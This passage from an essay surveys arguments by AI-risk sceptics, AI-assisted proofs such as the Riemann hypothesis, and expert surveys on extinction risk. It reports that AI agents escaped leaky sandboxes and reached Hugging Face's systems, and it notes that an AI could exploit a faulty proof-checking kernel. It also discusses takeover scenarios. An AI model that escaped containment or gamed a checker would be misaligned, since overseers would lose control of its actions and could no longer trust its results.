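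Two years earlier, in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hotz had explained why he wasn't worried. He did not believe that a machine could improve itself to overwhelming power overnight, and he expected powerful AIs to compete with one another instead of uniting against people. Better programming agents are relevant to his argument about speed, since an AI that improves itself has to write code, but not to his argument about competition.

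### LeCun's object on a table

Unlike Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun has not become deeply worried about AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He has always said machines will one day surpass people at everything, but he thinks large language models will not get them there.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, even if the machine was as powerful as "GPT-5000". He believed that no text anywhere explained this, because everyone knows it.

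Within months of ChatGPT's release, users had asked it the question and got the right answer. The model behind it had learned from text. Nobody needs to have written down the general rule, because text is full of people carrying trays and pushing trolleys, and a model has to get the consequences right to predict such text well. LeCun's claim that a machine would never learn this from text was therefore wrong as he stated it.

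His broader doubt, that language models lack a dependable grasp of the physical world, has held up better. He repeated it in Seoul on 12 October 2026, saying that such models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the results of an action (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). AMI Labs is building what he calls world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change when someone acts on it. According to the Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026, *图灵奖得主杨立昆*), he granted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said that robots still can't do many chores that a ten-year-old manages without training. Brooks's evidence about household robots supports this.

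### Errors that multiply

LeCun also argued that text predictors cannot plan. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In talks in 2023 he supposed that each token has some chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then:

chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)^n

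With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is right about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun said nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run it, read the error message and try again. In 2024, companies also began training models to reason at length before answering, and these models often notice a mistake and go back.

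Still, something like LeCun's formula describes agents. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, showed in 2025 that METR's early results fit a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour ones. But under the same model, every doubling of the horizon means the failure rate has halved, and since 2024 that has happened every three to four months. LeCun was right that small errors add up over a long task, but he wrongly assumed the error rate would stay high.

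Planning tests showed a similar pattern. From 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University asked language models to plan the moves that would turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, solved 98%. It solved only 53% when the researchers replaced the ordinary words with misleading ones, and 24% of problems that needed 20 moves or more. LeCun can say, as François Chollet does, that a system that searches through lines of reasoning is no longer a plain text predictor. Even if that is right, text predictors' inability to plan was little reason to feel safe, because companies added the extra training within two years.

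### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell debated Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto, in a public series called the Munk Debates. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed and 33% disagreed. Afterwards, 64% still agreed and 36% disagreed. LeCun and Mitchell won because the series awards victory to the side that gains votes, but a three-point shift is little evidence of how strong their arguments were.

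LeCun argued that present language models were too limited to be dangerous. He expected future machines to be much more capable, but said engineers would give them objectives and guardrails that they would have to obey. That month, he compared making such machines safe to making a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had built one.

His dismissal of the risks therefore depended on doubts about AI's abilities only in the near term. For very capable AI, it depended on whether engineers could control it. That position is respectable, and no test of coding or planning could refute all of it.

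### What LeCun said in October 2026

Forlini (2026) interviewed Yann LeCun for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies the phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article it refers to the incidents. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he said were "leaky and horribly designed".

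LeCun went further in Seoul eleven days later. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He said that AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. He added that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman machine could suddenly appear and rule over people.

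Almost all of these reasons are ones that he had given before agents could do professional programming.

| LeCun's reason in October 2026 | Earlier version | Old or new? |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI is not smart enough | In October 2023 he called the debate premature until someone could design a system that learns as well as a cat | Old, but with two exceptions added |
| Safety is ordinary engineering, as with jets | The turbojet comparison of June 2023 | Old |
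| Progress is gradual, so nothing will take over suddenly | In March 2024 he said that human-level AI would not arrive as a single event | Old |
| Defenders have more resources than attackers | In 2019 he argued that a machine built to stop a rogue one would beat it | Old in outline |
| Agents escaped because their sandboxes were badly built | None, since the incidents had not happened | An old reason applied to new events |

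He has therefore given up some of his doubts about AI's abilities but still dismisses the risks. The concession is larger than it sounds. Mathematics and software are the two fields where Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration, because computers can check the answers and so supply endless practice. Skill in these fields is also most of what an AI needs to help build its successor, and an AI does not have to understand how physical objects move to break into a computer.

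LeCun's account of the incidents creates a problem for his older argument. In a 2019 exchange with Stuart Russell and others, he wrote that people would have to be incompetent to build a powerful machine without a way to correct its objectives. In 2026 he told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right about the labs, the people building the most capable systems are failing at fairly simple containment, and he needs another reason to be confident in their successors.

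He also said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant this as reassurance that the agents had no wish to rebel, but Nick Bostrom's argument about AI risk never depended on such a wish.

金融界 reports that LeCun expects future systems to check their plans against safety constraints before they act, which present models can't do dependably. He admitted in Seoul that fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model what to refuse, cannot fully control the model and that users can get around its limits. In 박's more optimistic account, he said that fine-tuning can stop models from giving dangerous answers. The two accounts are compatible if he meant that it usually works. AMI Labs is developing the design he trusts, but companies are already giving agents of the kind he distrusts access to their systems. Someone who accepted everything he said about language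 models could reasonably be more worried about the next few years than he is.

### Michael Jordan's complaint about engineering

Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley and Inria in Paris, gave much the same explanation of the incidents that month. When Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, asked whether he considered superintelligence an absurd idea, he answered that it was "not absurd" but "a science-fiction term", and harmful once it dominates public discussion. He blamed the Hugging Face incident on bad engineering practice, saying that OpenAI had let its agents act without limits. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

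In a 2019 essay, Jordan described how doctors had told him and his pregnant wife that an ultrasound showed a raised risk of Down syndrome. He found that the risk statistics came from an older machine with a coarser picture, and that the newer machine was probably showing noise. He argued that the world needed a proper engineering discipline for systems that combine data with human decisions, and that imitating human intelligence was both far off and the wrong goal. He remains dismissive, but he now relies more on the claim that it is the wrong goal than on the claim that it is far off.

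Jordan also attacked the people giving the warnings. He called the young researchers at AI companies naive, said those who resign get to feel virtuous, and thought the companies wanted to avoid criticism when they went public. Some of that may be true, but a company can have a selfish reason to warn of a real danger.

Jordan criticizes the substance of Geoffrey Hinton's argument but gets it partly wrong. He says Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain works and can copy it in silicon. Hinton's worry in 2023 was that digital networks differ from brains and may be better, and this worry doesn't require a theory of the brain.

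The comparison with chemistry also supports the case made by people who fear superintelligence. Chemical plants became safer because governments and insurers made companies prove a process was safe before scaling it up, and many of these people want the same rule for AI. Jordan describes AI companies' requests for regulation as theatre. He could be right about the companies' motives and still agree with their critics that companies should not run experiments they can't contain.

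### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, make the most developed case for calm about AI's risks that doesn't depend on AI being weak. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet and to spread about as slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often treat as one: researchers find a new method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and finally whole industries reorganise around them. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices that suited steam engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and rules are strict.

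Their argument about control distinguishes capability from power, since an AI system can do large-scale harm only if people give it access to money, machines or networks. They expect companies to extend that access step by step, because a system that takes orders too literally will cause embarrassing failures in small jobs long before anyone trusts it with large ones. They also expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. For the remaining risks, they favor making society more resilient, for example through better cybersecurity, over restricting who may build AI.

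People who argue this way can concede a lot about AI's abilities. In September 2024 Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved the test, scoring 95% after he corrected errors in the marking. Neither Kapoor nor Narayanan had to rethink the essay, because it contained no prediction that agents would fail such tests. Newsroom America reports that when METR published its November update, Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

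The best reply is that AI companies don't have to wait for the rest of the economy. They can use a new model to help develop the next one the day they finish it, without persuading a regulator or rebuilding a factory. METR's figure of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests that they are doing so. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. For example, if one doubling of capability takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within 12 months.

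Real research would hit limits well before that, since experiments need computer chips and time. Mowshowitz reports that METR has so far found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but researchers often discover a bottleneck only when they reach it.

A second reply is that companies were supposed to give agents access to the world in careful steps, but OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems without anyone deciding to let them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people noticed, the damage was limited, and companies learn from such failures, as airlines did. The disagreement is then about whether every failure will be small enough to learn from.

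Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread slowly, have said what would prove them wrong. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed in the near future. The argument about slow spread is therefore reassuring only if AGI itself is slow to arrive, which is a claim about capability.

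### Sceptics about speed and scale

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) offers evidence that it will be slow. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in practice and 41 times what Google found. METR would expect some gap, because its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic marking, which real work seldom has.

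Whether the gap grows matters more than its size. If real tasks lagged by a constant factor of 33, they would be five doublings behind, or less than two years at the current rate. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, forecasts based on METR's chart will be off by more each year, though four months is a short period to judge from.

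Dan Williams tries to set out what a reasonable doubter should now believe, a position he calls "responsible AI scepticism". People who hold it accept that progress has been rapid. They don't call models stochastic parrots, deny abilities that models plainly have, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. Williams counts Pinker and Narayanan among them. He doubts a package of three claims: that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world almost at once.

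One of his reasons is that extraordinary changes are rare, so the claim that the largest and fastest one in history is coming needs extraordinary evidence. Bryan Caplan has made a similar argument from the long record of failed doomsday predictions. Williams draws a more modest conclusion from it. He writes that he knows of no "knockdown arguments" for scepticism, so sceptics have to allow that the other side may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. At most, he says, the arguments show that people are wrong about the speed and scale of the change, and the best of them are not arguments against its direction.

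Some sceptics concede less. After Anthropic employees warned of mass deaths, Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. This is a traditional doubt about AI's capabilities, and only the arrival of superintelligence could refute it outright.

Williams's argument that strange things rarely happen should count for less each time one does, because how surprising a claim is depends on what has already happened. Someone who in 2020 called it extraordinary that AI would write most of a software company's code would have been right to demand strong evidence, and would since have received it. Williams seems to accept that the argument has weakened, since he thinks the record on capabilities favours the people he affectionately calls crazy.

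His concession about direction also makes his scepticism less reassuring than it sounds. If superintelligence takes twenty years instead of two, people will be safer only if they use the extra time to learn how to control it, and a public that hears "not yet" may well decide to wait. A slower approach would still help by bringing more warnings and more chances to correct mistakes.

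## Research mathematics, 2025 to 2026

When Yann LeCun said in October 2026 that AI merely replays human knowledge, he made an exception for mathematics. He would have had much less reason to do so a year earlier. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal in this contest for school students. But Olympiad problems have known answers, and contestants have only a few hours. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, pointed out that good research takes months or years. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted that week, Litt listed likely obstacles for AI, such as long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data, though he allowed that developers might soon overcome some or all of them.

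### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

At the end of 2025, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems, each with no progress on its main question for at least a decade. OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000, though Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving.

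On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Hours earlier, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made. A dispute over credit followed. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results, and on 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

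Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. Aaronson explains it by pretending that each whole number *x* is prime with probability 1/ln *x*, independently of the others. The hypothesis is that the true number of primes up to *n* never differs from the number expected under this assumption by much more than √*n*. The expected number of primes up to a million is about 78,627, and the true number is 78,498. The difference of 129 is well within the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

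By October AI had already proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to *n* to roughly *n*^(7/8) instead of *n*^(1/2). For primes up to 10^24, that means an error of at most around 10^21, compared with around 10^12 under the full hypothesis. Aaronson thinks the weaker version had most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory.

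### What the computer checked

A formal proof includes every step, even those that a journal proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition David Hilbert proposed about a hundred years ago, in which a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. If the list already contains *A* and "*A* implies *B*", the next line may be *B*.

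A computer can check a formal proof without understanding it. In Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, a small program called a kernel checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof to know that the conclusion follows. Someone still has to read the theorem, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless.

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, certified it the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted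 the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. Aaronson points out that faulty kernels have accepted proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a fault to get a false proof accepted. Claude wrote one of the checkers, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), but outsiders contributed several others, and a false proof would have had to pass every checker.

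### How much Alpöge did

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from the letter in which Alpöge announced the proof. Alpöge writes that he chose the direction. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified problem, and he found the real setting to try them in. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

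The step Alpöge admired most came from Claude. The proof needed a substitute for a tool that works in a simpler version of the problem but is hard to find among the whole numbers. The two of them were considering chaining together operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √*X* of them for a sum of length *X*. He says there were tens of such moments. His timeline starts on 6 October, with a result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November, so the proof took about six weeks.

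By this account, an expert chose the direction and an AI system worked out much of the proof. The account comes mainly from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, which had gone public the day before he announced the proof. 虎嗅网 reports that he admitted the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive. Sutherland called the result a victory for humans, and Alpöge's choice of direction does seem to have been essential. But that offers little reassurance about the dangers of AI, because AI companies employ plenty of experts who can choose a direction.

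### A warning sign that forecasters put in 2035

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote after the announcement that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Mowshowitz quotes his two arguments. The first is that when AI solved earlier famous problems, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether those were just the ones that happened to be easy for machines. That explanation works less well for a problem people had singled out beforehand.

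Second, he argued that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nobody could make a bomb from that uranium yet, but the same equipment might soon produce uranium that could be used in one.

Yudkowsky did not list who had named the hypothesis as a warning sign. Its best-known earlier link with danger is Marvin Minsky's thought experiment, in which a machine told to prove the hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Minsky used it as an example of a harmless-sounding goal, not as a warning sign. Claude has now helped to prove the hypothesis without taking over anything, but this is only mildly reassuring because the proof did not require resources on that scale.

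The proof came much earlier than forecast. In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted it for the 2040s, and a week before the announcement their forecast was still 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. When asked, Claude also put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at only 0.05%.

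Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis three months before the proof and failed, but had produced a related result about prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Like Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 remark about chess programs, this was a fair description of the present but a poor guide to what would happen next.

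Some people then began to expect much more of AI. Traders on one prediction market had put the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, the central question of theoretical computer science, before 2028 at 5%. Within a week they raised it to over 50%, which Mowshowitz called an overreaction.

### Gary Marcus before the proofs

Gary Marcus is probably the best-known critic of large language models, but he has never thought human-level AI impossible. In a 2013 New Yorker essay, *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, he expected machines to surpass people at nearly everything, including mathematics, by the end of the century.

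In March 2022 Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. Supporters of scaling expected neural networks to keep improving as developers made them bigger. Marcus answered that this pattern in past results might not last, and that the networks would stay unreliable unless developers combined them with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He took the same side in that year's email debate with Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker.

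Some of Marcus's doubts could also be tested. The bet he offered Elon Musk in 2022 covered five tasks, including the one about bug-free code. Another was to translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer could check. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Claude did this in 2026 for Fermat's Last Theorem and thousands of pages of mathematics behind it, in 11 days. Marcus has not strictly lost on this item, because one theorem doesn't show that AI can do the same for arbitrary proofs, but he looks likely to lose.

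He was therefore too pessimistic about how far AI would get. Like Pinker, he was partly right that making models larger would not be enough on its own. In mathematics, Lean was one of the additions.

Marcus doubted AI's abilities but still worried about its risks. In March 2023 he signed the same pause letter as Yoshua Bengio. In an essay that month, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he explained that his near-term worry was mediocre AI that was unreliable but in use everywhere. In May he urged US senators to require safety reviews before companies release such systems widely. Marcus worries partly about the same weakness of language models that LeCun has cited as a reason not to worry about them.

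### Marcus on extinction

In 2025 Marcus reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for the Times Literary Supplement. He found its central argument flawed but valued the book as a call to take AI risk seriously. A year later Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) responded to this claim in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, which reused parts of his review and appeared two days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement.

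| Marcus's reason | Does it depend on a capability doubt? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are not superintelligent yet | Yes, though he expects that they will be eventually | Early arrival of superintelligence |
| Machines are not trying to take over, and will not be soon | Mostly not | Systems that seek control |
| Nobody has explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone | No; he grants the superintelligence for the sake of argument | A credible account of how it could |
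| People at AI companies have no special knowledge of how the world works outside technology | No | Evidence about the people |

The third reason matters most because it would still hold if superintelligence arrived. People who predict extinction are in effect imagining a war between humans and machines, and Marcus complains that they know nothing about how war works. Killing everyone is certainly much harder than causing a terrible disaster, since people live on every continent, some in very remote places.

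Yudkowsky usually answers that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a strong one without being able to say which moves will do it. That is a fair reply to a demand for exact details. But Marcus is entitled to ask for a plausible way that all eight billion people could be wiped out, because the two sides disagree partly about whether anything could do that, whereas everyone knows that a chess player can lose.

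His argument does not cover every meaning of existential risk, because a machine that took permanent control but left most people alive would not have to win a war of annihilation. His title also limits the claim to 2030, which leaves open what he thinks about 2050.

Marcus sees other dangers in AI. In the same essay he writes that AI is already doing harm, and he criticises the companies for building something that their own staff think could kill everyone. He thinks enabling OpenAI and Anthropic may prove one of the worst things humanity has ever done, because he fears the concentration of power in a few companies. He blames "Doomers" for helping them, arguing that each warning brings in more investment, though this would not make the warnings false.

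### Marcus on the proofs

When OpenAI released its hundreds of results in October, Marcus complained that the company had not described its method or said how often that method failed. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the new system might be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificially generated training data "with no generality whatsoever", and that nobody could tell which from what OpenAI had released.

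By 22 November Marcus was leaning towards the second answer. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but cautioned against reading too much into it. He argued that current AI could not have done it without Alpöge's guidance. He also stressed the role of Lean and Mathlib, whose more than two million lines took hundreds or perhaps thousands of people years to build. Biology and business have nothing similar. He recalled predicting in 2024 that checkable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and so far he has been right.

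Some of Marcus's details are less accurate. He wrote that the proof was 250,000 pages long, as Alpöge had claimed. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted the next day that this figure was a "joke", and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. According to 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), Alpöge had expected mathematicians to see the humour, and he apologised. Marcus could not have known this when he wrote. But he also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof, when he could have known that the letter described new ideas.

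Marcus compared the result with Deep Blue's win in 1997, as an impressive use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. But Claude, unlike Deep Blue, belongs to a family of models that also write software, answer legal questions and hold conversations. Lean and Mathlib are specialised in the way Marcus describes, but Lean checked the steps, many of which Claude proposed. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) thinks the result may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol that no expert had expected.

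Despite their different tones, Marcus and Yudkowsky both think the methods work best where a computer can check the answer. Marcus finds this limiting because most work in medicine and business can't be checked that way, while Yudkowsky is alarmed that much of AI research can. METR's finding that models still do worse on research tasks that require judgement gives Marcus some support. But the fields he lists as ones where the methods won't help are biology, business and robotics, and the list would be reassuring only if it also included AI development.

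He concedes that the result is remarkable but discounts it as a step towards AGI. He had published his main argument against extinction by 2030 a year before the Navier–Stokes announcement, and he still held that view after it. The November essay is about mathematics and the stock market, and does not discuss extinction.

### Is a proof that nobody understands a proof?

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a more basic objection, that what Alpöge and Claude produced is not a proof in the sense that matters. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because a proof lets them accept a result without taking anyone's word for it. A proof must therefore be intelligible and shareable, so that in principle anyone with the training can follow it and see why the theorem is true. Nobody can follow 17 million lines of Lean, so a mathematician who believes the theorem because the checkers accepted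 it is relying on a machine's testimony.

The standard that a person must be able to survey a whole proof predates the current debate about AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting their work meant changing the idea of proof, because no mathematician could survey the whole argument. Most mathematicians accepted the proof anyway.

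The Lean code is a proof by Hilbert's definition, which doesn't mention understanding. The disagreement is partly about the word "proof", because a proof has two purposes, to establish that a theorem is true and to explain why. The Lean code establishes truth more reliably than most journal articles, which often contain gaps and small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. It has not yet explained why the theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The astrophysicist Katie Mack joked that people used to be reasonably sure of the hypothesis without knowing why, and now they are sure without knowing why (Wicho, 2026, *¿Una prueba matemática que sólo una máquina entiende es una prueba?*).

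An explanation may come after the proof. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wants his colleagues to give less credit for proving a result first and more for digesting proofs, so that a result ends up with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Alpöge expects others to simplify his argument massively. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) compares mathematicians of the past to someone who was both telescope and astronomer; if AI becomes the telescope, people can still interpret what it finds.

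De Toffoli and Duede may well be right about what mathematicians should want, but their objection doesn't make AI any less dangerous. A system that can find correct answers has that ability whether or not anyone can follow its reasoning. If anything, the gap in understanding should worry people. People can trust a mathematical result they can't follow because a kernel checks every step, but no kernel can check whether an AI system's plan for a power grid, or its design for a successor, is safe.

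### Mathematicians who had doubted

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, that by 2030 AI would still be unable to write papers on its own that matched the best published in 2025. The benchmark was the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's top journals. Litt stood to win $250 or lose $750, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

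Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Litt expected to lose his bet. He conceded in August, after OpenAI's ten results, although the Annals had not yet accepted a paper by an AI and the bet had more than three years left. Unlike many of the experts Philip Tetlock studied, Litt admitted he was wrong.

In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, the professor said he had been wrong about the timing and about what the task required. He had assumed that a machine able to write one Annals paper could write any Annals paper. Instead, AI did excellent work in a small part of mathematics despite lacking many skills that human mathematicians use, because its superhuman abilities in other areas compensated.

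He now sounds hopeful about mathematics. He thinks it is probably better for science that he lost, and that the field may be at the start of an amazing period of growth. Earlier in 2026 he said he expected to be doing the best work of his life in five years. The danger he describes is that universities and funders will fail to adapt.

Buzzard made a less explicit forecast when he planned his project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, for which he received £1 million over five years. After Claude formalised the theorem in 11 days, he wrote that mathematicians would soon be formalising new research as they went along, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than he had. The Next Web estimates the run would have cost about $300,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for a similar model.

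Other mathematicians are gloomier about their subject. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis wrote in May 2026 that he was stunned by how fast things had moved and saw an "existential threat" to the discipline. Buckmaster, who had been competing to solve Navier–Stokes, said "the game is up", as Wright (2026) reported in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*.

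These views concern the future of a profession. Litt's bet and Buzzard's plan were about what AI could do in mathematics, and neither man used them to dismiss a danger to humanity, so neither had a dismissal to withdraw. Like the people who doubted that computers would master Go, these mathematicians show how experts respond to a surprise, and on the whole they responded well.

Litt's explanation of his mistake also applies to arguments about risk. Rodney Brooks and others have listed human abilities that a machine would need to be dangerous, and taken comfort from the ones machines lacked. Litt had a similar list for mathematics in July 2025. Some of the missing abilities proved easier to add than he expected, and AI turned out not to need some of the others.

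## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show about whole groups

Daniel Litt conceded his bet in public, but most AI researchers have never made a public bet, and few journalists ask them about extinction. Surveys can collect these researchers' views. In 2016 Oren Etzioni surveyed senior researchers but asked only when superintelligence would arrive. The same year AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began a series of surveys about both the danger and the date. It has since repeated the survey three times with nearly identical questions.

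### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, invites everyone she can reach who has published at certain leading AI conferences. Like the earlier rounds, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses two measures of human-level AI. One is the year by which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is the year by which machines could take over every occupation completely. The table shows the years by which researchers as a group gave each a 50% chance, and the median probability they gave to human extinction or something similarly bad.

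| Survey | Replies | Every task | Every occupation | Extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the second and third surveys. Researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and their forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction did not change.

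This may not be a failure to update, though it looks like one. The extinction questions either set no deadline or allow a hundred years. A researcher who saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2060 had already counted much of the danger it would bring this century, so moving that date to 2047 adds little to their estimate of the risk. To go far above 5%, they would also have to become more pessimistic about how such machines will behave or how well people can prepare in the time left.

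AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Over half of the 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that between 38% and 51% did so in 2023, depending on the wording. Alexander doesn't say which wording his figure comes from, so the rise may be very small.

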